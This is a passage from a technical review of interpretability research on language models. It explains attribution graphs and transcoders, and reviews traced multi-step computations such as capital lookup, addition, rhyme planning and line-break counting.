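Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its write vector and e_t is the read vector of t. The matrix J sums every route from s to t, whether directly along the residual stream or through one or more attention heads. If the two features are at the same position and no route passes through a head, J only rescales, and the bracketed term is essentially the virtual weight. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge is a sum of such terms, one for each layer it writes to before t reads the stream.

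The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes and input tokens, add up to its full input before the threshold. Some of that input may come from nodes that nobody can interpret.

The software computes all the edges into a target t together, because calculating each pair separately would take too long. It puts t's read vector into the stream at t's layer and position and runs a backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients in training, with the MLPs blocked and the frozen parts treated as constants. This yields a vector at every earlier layer and position. The edge from a source to t is the dot product of the vector at the source's layer and position with the source's write vector, times the source's activation. Each target needs one pass, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

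Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the algorithm. It works backwards from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. On long prompts, users can limit it to the features that matter most. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, used a limit of 7,500 features.

### Indirect influence and pruning

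Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, including those that run through other features. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target, so that each edge becomes a share of the target's input. If M is the matrix of these shares, M² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

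B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because no path leads back to an earlier node.

For example, in a three-node graph, the source might provide 0.6 of the middle node's input and 0.1 of the output's input, while the middle node provides 0.5 of the output's input. The direct path contributes 0.1 and the path through the middle node contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the source's total influence on the output is 0.4, four times the contribution of the direct edge alone.

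The same example shows how researchers score a graph. Suppose the source is an input token and error nodes provide the remaining 0.4 of the input to both the middle node and the output. The errors' total influence on the output, both directly and through the middle node, is then 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of errors, here 0.4. The completeness score is less strict. It averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. Here that share is 0.6 for both nodes, so the score is also 0.6. Because errors can enter at every step, a long chain can have a low replacement score even when each link looks fairly complete.

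Taking absolute values discards the signs of the edges. If the source's direct edge were negative, its two paths would push the output in opposite directions, but its influence would still be 0.4. The measure shows how much a node is involved, but the original edges are needed to tell whether it raises or lowers the output.

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. They prune edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, but the choice affects both the graph's size and its completeness score. On one prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, with pruned nodes counted as errors. The usual 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and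 a score of 0.58.

Features that are inactive on a prompt do not appear in its graph, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that familiar names suppress. To see why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know about these features already or find them by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person.

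### Grouping features and steering them

Many of the remaining nodes do nearly the same job. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, and all three features feed the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one "supernode". In the simplified graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a path to features that promote the word's initial, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

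Supernodes make a graph readable, but they depend on the researcher's judgement and on the prompt. One feature in the team's "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The team tried clustering features automatically by write vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying a supernode in the original model and checking whether later supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts. With a CLT, adding a feature's write vectors layer by layer during the run could count the same effect twice, because the feature's contribution to layer 3 may partly be a consequence of what it wrote to layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers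 in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model compute normally only after that range.

Hanna and colleagues used this procedure on Gemma 2 2B with the Dallas prompt. The graph contained a group of Texas features, and the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland contained a group of California features. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

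If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, because the edge was calculated from the same weights. The real test is whether the change carries on from B to later features and to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use multipliers that pushed features well below zero to change an output, and they suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

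### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. When they used a cross-layer transcoder instead, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. They suggest that models repeat features across layers because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth and normalisation divides by that norm, so old information fades unless later layers reinforce it.

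In a published pair of graphs for one prompt, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For another prompt, the CLT and per-layer graphs had almost equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Shorter chains would produce this pattern because they have fewer steps at which errors can enter.

A per-layer graph is more tedious to read and easier to break, since one missing feature breaks the trace. But it can also show interactions that a CLT graph hides. In the Copenhagen example, these were the city features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. This matters when using attribution graphs to count a model's steps, because a short path through a CLT may represent many layers of computation in the model.

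### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word. Induction heads do this kind of attending and copying, so the graph explains less here than the older analysis of small models did. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model picked that option.

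Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover the missing part by splitting up the attention scores. Each score multiplies the stream at the reading position (the query side) with the stream at a position it might read from (the key side). If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (u_m · W_QK v_n) + terms for biases and errors

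The a's and u's are the activations and directions of the features on the query side, and the b's and v's are those on the key side. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, but sorting them by size puts the important ones first. For example, when the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one large term pairs "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and another pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself.

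The researcher also needs to know which head carried an edge. Two transcoder features ten layers apart may be connected through any chain of heads in between, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. Head h then contributes

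a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_OV,h v_s) × (attention weight of h)

to the edge between s and t, where the v's are now the directions of those two features. The price is that the MLPs are back, and effects that run through them are only local approximations again.

In the "Sally" example, the heads that copied the name attended to features for both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already moved the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as in the classic induction circuit. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side of the relevant heads (about 3–10% of all heads) made the model predict typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. It remained unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier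 steps.

The method explains attention scores, but after the softmax, the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word had a low score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits up attention scores, in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, but divides them among a few interpretable subspaces it finds in each head's queries and keys.

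Another approach is to replace the attention layers as well. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute called Lorsa, which has thousands of heads. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. In February 2026, the research group behind OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package for this kind of work, combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. Since April, users have been able to generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Attention steps that used to be hidden inside edges appear in these graphs as triangular nodes among the round transcoder features.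 Clicking on a triangle lists the query and key features that contributed most to where it attended.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of attention's contribution to an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary GPT-2. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

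### Automating the labels

Software produces the pruned graph automatically. A researcher then labels and groups its features, which takes one to two hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Patel, Zhang and Hu tried to automate this work with a language model. Their pipeline gives GPT-5 mini five texts that strongly activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and prompts it for a short description. GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups.

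They compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.

| Grouping | Finding the member feature | Finding the texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
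| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The first test probably favours the pipeline, because the pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions and the test gives higher scores to groups with similar descriptions. A person may instead group features that play the same role in the graph. On the second test, the pipeline and the humans were about equal.

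Another experiment tested whether the groups affect the model's answer, which neither of these tests checks. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, each with a state or a country as the intermediate step. The pipeline found a group for that step in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activation made it more likely, including on questions the model had got wrong. In two of the three failures, the pipeline had overlooked the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain any.

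The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features, which is cheap enough for exploration. The team annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They looked at the best ten themselves and thought two were worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water.

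But capitals are an easy case. On arithmetic, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew was there. It also ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges, so it sorts features by topic without considering how they interact. Patel and colleagues tested only one traced model and one annotating model. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo use more evidence, grouping features by how they respond to related prompts that a language model writes. Yang and colleagues still had human experts annotate their graphs because they considered this the most accurate option.

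### Open tools

Outside researchers can now do all of this on small and medium-sized models. Hanna and colleagues' library needs only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders, and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free cloud GPU. Neuronpedia offers the same functions for a few models without programming.

Training the transcoders takes the most computing resources, especially for CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library that trained a CLT of about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The paper reports replacement scores of around 0.8, which is higher than Ameisen and colleagues report, but the models and prompts differ, so the higher number doesn't mean that its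 CLTs are better. Its graphs still freeze attention. Zhuo and colleagues have since released the weights of their CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

All these tools produce one graph per prompt. The graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts may contain different features even if the model solves both prompts in the same way. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into a single account of how a model does a task.

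## Which multi-step computations have been found inside language models?

Many of the best-known chains come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their cases therefore show that a model can compute an answer in several steps, but not how often it does.

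### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In one branch of the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both branches feed a group of features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step inference with a memorised association.

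Lindsey and colleagues checked the branches by suppressing one group of features at a time in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly affected the capital-promoting ones, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-promoting features, the model no longer answered with capitals.

They then replaced Texas with California, as Hanna and colleagues later did in Gemma 2 2B, and the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't produce this answer, because the prompt still contains "Dallas". Swapping in places that aren't U.S. states also worked, though some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

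*MicroLens* (2026) repeats the swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, using lens directions instead of transcoder features. On the questions about U.S. cities that the model answers correctly, the Jacobian lens shows the state at the city's token from layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens doesn't show it until layer 22. By layer 25, attention has copied the state to the final "is", where both lenses show the state before they show the capital. The model answered only 25 of the 46 city questions correctly, and many of its wrong answers named the state itself.

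A successful swap is evidence of two steps only if it changes the state features alone. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, redirecting Gemma 2's answer to another capital can require changing the city features, the state features, the capital features or some combination, depending on the states involved. The paper counts a swap as successful if any of these works, but changing the capital features would redirect the output even if the model never used the state.

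*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports a stricter test on Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the city's last token, Shalev Merin replaced only the part of the model's state that encodes the country with the same part from a question about another country. Over 1,038 pairs of questions, this produced the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. Replacing the whole state at that token succeeded in 85% of pairs, so the part that encodes the country accounts for most of the effect. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could also identify the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the country there changed nothing, and neither did replacing the whole state. The model therefore uses the country at the city's last token but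 not at the end of the prompt, which a lens or classifier could not have shown without an intervention.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found several paths running in parallel, with no step for carrying a 1 as a person would on paper. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. There is also a path of intermediate precision. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Late in the model, the paths jointly activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

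Each path contains an intermediate step, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup-table feature. The one on the last-digit path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. They show why such a step has to exist. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If it reads two numbers, its total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Writing f(1, 4) for the total on 1 + 4, this means that

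f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both totals on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one total on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't read the two numbers directly. It needs an earlier layer of features for particular pairs. Standard neurons face the same limit, but gated neurons, which multiply two readings, can get around it.

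Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit path and left the size path almost intact. The model then confidently answered "98", as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave "91", although the same pattern would predict "92", from 6 + 6. Suppressing the rough-size features on either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if information about the size remained but the last digit was lost.

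When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add separately.

The same lookup feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and took about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45.

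The result of an addition can also feed another step. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate a later group of features that uses 9 as an input. The multiplication here depends on the result of the addition, whereas the paths for 36 + 59 run in parallel until the end.

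Ameisen and colleagues also recorded how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and calculated the virtual weights among the features involved. Most of the connections made sense given what the features respond to. They conclude that the model uses several heuristics in combination "rather than a coherent procedural program", and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

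### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model writes the second line. These word features feed features that promote "rabbit" at the end of that line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

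The team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one position at a time. Only the intervention at the newline changed the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" in the same way and let the model write the whole line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the rest of the line usually suited that word. For example, when they injected "green" into a poem about light, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a peaceful night.

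The planned word also affects the words before it. When the model chooses "like" in "His hunger was like", the "rabbit" features influence the choice by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to choose wording that suited "habit" instead. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

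### Where planning appears in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that a model isn't necessarily planning just because its later output can be predicted from its current activations, though researchers sometimes call this planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but needs no plan. In one of the paper's experiments, models had to continue a story with a new animal, and for some of them a classifier predicted the animal fairly well from the activations at the last token of the prompt. But replacing those activations with ones from a prompt that led to a different animal made the models write the different animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

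The paper therefore sets two conditions. The model must have a representation of a future word or concept that causes it to produce that word later (forward planning). The same representation must cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). If an "Austin" feature at the word "Texas" leads the model to write "The capital of Texas is Austin", the feature satisfies the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

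The experiments use five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The simplest tasks require planning one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time. Only the largest model exceeded 80% when "an" was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

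In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely on examples the model had got right. Multiplying them by five on examples it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, whereas boosting random features didn't help. Holding all other features fixed, so that the planned word could only affect the output directly, made these effects much weaker, so the planned word must act mostly through intermediate features. On examples where "a" was correct, none of these interventions did much, probably because the model outputs "a" by default.

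The models had a similar difficulty with "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because one dog remains. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. Smaller ones often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. In Spanish, the models had to choose "el" or "la" to match the noun that came next. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active. The active ones tended to represent the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

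The models mostly did not plan whole lines. Given the paper's 985 opening lines for couplets, the largest model found a true rhyme for about 60%. It typically began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the rhyme features there were replaced with those of another couplet, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they plan forward. If they also planned backward, the words leading up to the rhyme would change to suit it. To test this, the experimenters removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model found that rhyme no more often after the steered lines than after the original ones.

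A few couplets did show planning over a short phrase. For example, a feature promoting "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night", and adding that feature to unrelated stories sometimes produced the same phrase.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline plan in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word. When Jacopin steered at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin had searched for features that promote rhyming words, which could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a poem with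 a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The result fits the Qwen-3 circuit, which retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line only when the model is about to write the rhyming word. Jacopin treats it as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, since these models and their transcoders are far smaller.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, with implicit planning in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. It also requires both forward and backward planning, but it defines backward planning as using the plan to generate the words before the goal. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models changed those words too, but did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a position "planning-compatible" if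 the coming rhyme is unusually easy to decode there, and a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activation there redirects the rhyme.

### Following a chain of variable assignments

In a pretrained model, nobody knows exactly which facts and shortcuts training has supplied. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, avoided this problem by training a transformer from scratch on a single task. Each input has 16 assignments and a final query, as in this shortened example:

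p = 7
d = 4
m = p
c = m
#c:

The answer is 7, because c refers to m, m refers to p, and p is 7. This chain has three hops, and d = 4 is a distractor. The training programs needed one to four hops and often included long distractor chains, some of which branched off the correct one. The model has 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters.

The model learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to guess the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. Programs with more hops were easier at this stage, because long chains tend to start near the top. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, and the model did well at every number of hops. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

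Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 hops. Accuracy stayed high when the starting number was below the first two lines, but otherwise fell as the number of hops increased. The longest chains may be easier than they sound. If the programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three others, so most variables would share the same value.

To trace the route, Wu and colleagues copied each program with a different starting number. They patched the copy's residual stream into the original, one token and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. For programs the early-line guesses couldn't solve, the tokens where the patch changed the answer this way formed a path through the layers. In the example, the number would start at the 7, move to the p in "m = p", then to the m in "c = m", and then to the query.

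Patching individual heads showed that the number moves through the first hop mainly via head 5 in layer 6 and, to a lesser extent, head 7 in layer 7. The main heads for the second and third hops are in layers 7, 8 and 9, and one head in layer 8 is used in both. Heads in layer 11 bring the number to the output. The reuse of the layer 8 head suggests that the model represents a value similarly at each hop. The evidence is weaker for the longest chains because the signal disappeared after the second assignment in four-hop programs.

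The model kept using its early guess. When a chain of two or more hops starts on line 1, the first layers copy the number straight to the last token, and the step-by-step route takes over only when this copy would give the wrong answer. This explains why accuracy on line-1 answers collapses when a program is much shorter or longer than those in training.

The model also seems to store variables' values and names separately. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encode the numerical value and 26 that encode the name. Swapping only the value directions produced the intended answer 92% of the time, and swapping the name directions did so 87% of the time. They also tried to read out a table of every variable and its current value, but their best classifier recovered the whole table only 9% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model tracks only what it needs. The classifier's failure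 is weak evidence for this, though, because Shalev Merin found that ordinary classifiers often can't read even a single digit that is demonstrably present in a model's activations.

### Counting characters to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict the line breaks, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these is explicit in the input, which is a list of token numbers. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and it adapted to every width by the third line.

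Their main example has lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit. The model predicts a newline after these steps:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last newline. A head roughly multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter. No head is accurate alone, but five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the count.
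2. In a similar way, the model computes the line width and stores it at the newline tokens.
3. Later heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width and estimate how many characters are left.
4. Near the end of the model, this estimate meets the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, features that promote a newline become active.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that represent the character count, each of which responds to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, so usually two or three are active at once. As the count rises, one feature fades while the next grows, and the residual stream moves smoothly along a curve. When they averaged the stream for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting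 line that looks like a helix from some angles.

The curve makes the comparison in step 3 possible. If the model stored the count i and the width k as single numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product i × k grows with either number without peaking when they are close. A simplified version of the model's solution stores both on a circle, with i at an angle of iθ and k at an angle of kθ. The dot product of the two points is then

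cos((k − i)θ)

which is largest when i equals k. If the head's query-key matrix first turns the count by a further εθ, the result is cos((k − i − ε)θ), which is largest when ε characters are left. The head then attends most strongly to the previous newline shortly before the line is full, whatever the width.

Boundary heads do much the same on the real curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transform them, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model has several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the whole range.

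The last step is simpler because the model stores the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these representations. Removing the directions for the count had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activation for another count changed the prediction as expected. They also disrupted the prediction by inserting "@@" into the prose without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes, so the insertion drew attention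 away from the newline. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

This computation has a clear order, but it is awkward to describe with separate on-off features. No feature stands for "42 characters", and the boundaries between the ten features are partly a product of the transcoder-like network that learned them. Describing a boundary head with features means listing the connection between every count feature and every width feature, although a single rotation summarises them all. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". They don't consider the feature description wrong, and they needed it to find the curve. They had tried simple classifiers and patching first, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

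Curves of this kind may not be general. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves for quantities that the token itself determines. Quantities that require information from several positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count in Claude lies on a curve even though it requires adding up information from many positions, so either this pattern has exceptions or larger models behave differently.

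### Intermediate values, parallel routes and narrow prompts

| Case | Value that experimenters changed | Other routes to the answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | State or country | Direct link from city to capital | One traced in detail in Claude; hundreds tested in open models |
| Addition | Last digit, rough size | The two paths run in parallel | One sum traced; features mapped on 10,000 |
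| Rhyme (Claude) | Planned last word | Perhaps finding a rhyme at the end | A few traced; 25 poems steered |
| "a" or "an" (Qwen-3) | Coming noun | Choosing "a" by default | 458 short descriptions |
| Variable chains | Number at each assignment | Copying the number from line 1 | Synthetic programs only |
| Line breaks | Characters so far, characters left | Several heads share each estimate | Prose at 28 line widths |

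If changing an intermediate value changes the answer, the model uses that value, but it might still manage without it. The case for necessity is strongest for variable chains that start below the second line, where the known shortcuts fail, and for line breaks, where removing the count harms newline prediction and little else. Choosing "an" also requires some information about the next word, since the default article is wrong. "Texas" is less clearly necessary for "Austin", because the shortcut from Dallas might sometimes be enough. In Claude's poems, the model can still find another rhyme when its planned word is removed.

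Addition needs both of its main paths, but they can run in parallel. Its graph has many features but few serial steps, so the size of a graph is a poor guide to the length of the computation. The variable chains, by contrast, move very little information through several layers in order.

These studies are limited in different ways. Wu and colleagues tested their model on 49,000 programs, but it was trained only on this task. The Claude cases come from a general-purpose model, but each typically starts from one example that the tracing method handled well. Later experiments on capitals cover many more prompts, but they mainly test one intermediate step, the state or country, rather than the whole graph.

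## Does a traced chain show the steps the model really takes?

Ameisen and colleagues describe their steering tests of attribution graphs as very coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried the change at different layers and kept the layer with the largest effect. A graph implies thousands of finer predictions that nobody has checked. Some may be wrong because the graph misses part of the computation, or because it reaches the right output by steps the model doesn't take. Even if a graph passed every test, a different graph might pass them too.

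### How much the transcoders miss

The best-known fidelity figures date from 2025. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features and 235 active, had a normalised error of 21.7%.

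This CLT's 11.5% error builds up from layer to layer, which is why it matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. The one-in-four figure, by contrast, is Lindsey and colleagues' own judgement of how often they gained satisfying insight into Haiku. It also counts as failures the prompts where the interesting step was determining where an attention head attends.

The 2026 figures from Zhuo and colleagues and from Draye and colleagues don't show a clear trend, because they come from different models, prompts or measures. None of these numbers comes from a current frontier model.

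This kind of failure is visible because error nodes show where the trace breaks off and how much influence comes from unexplained sources. But a graph with small error nodes can still be wrong in a way they don't reveal.

### The right output by other steps

To look for such cases, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the activations at one layer, both in the original model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The gap grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the response. Larger CLTs, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

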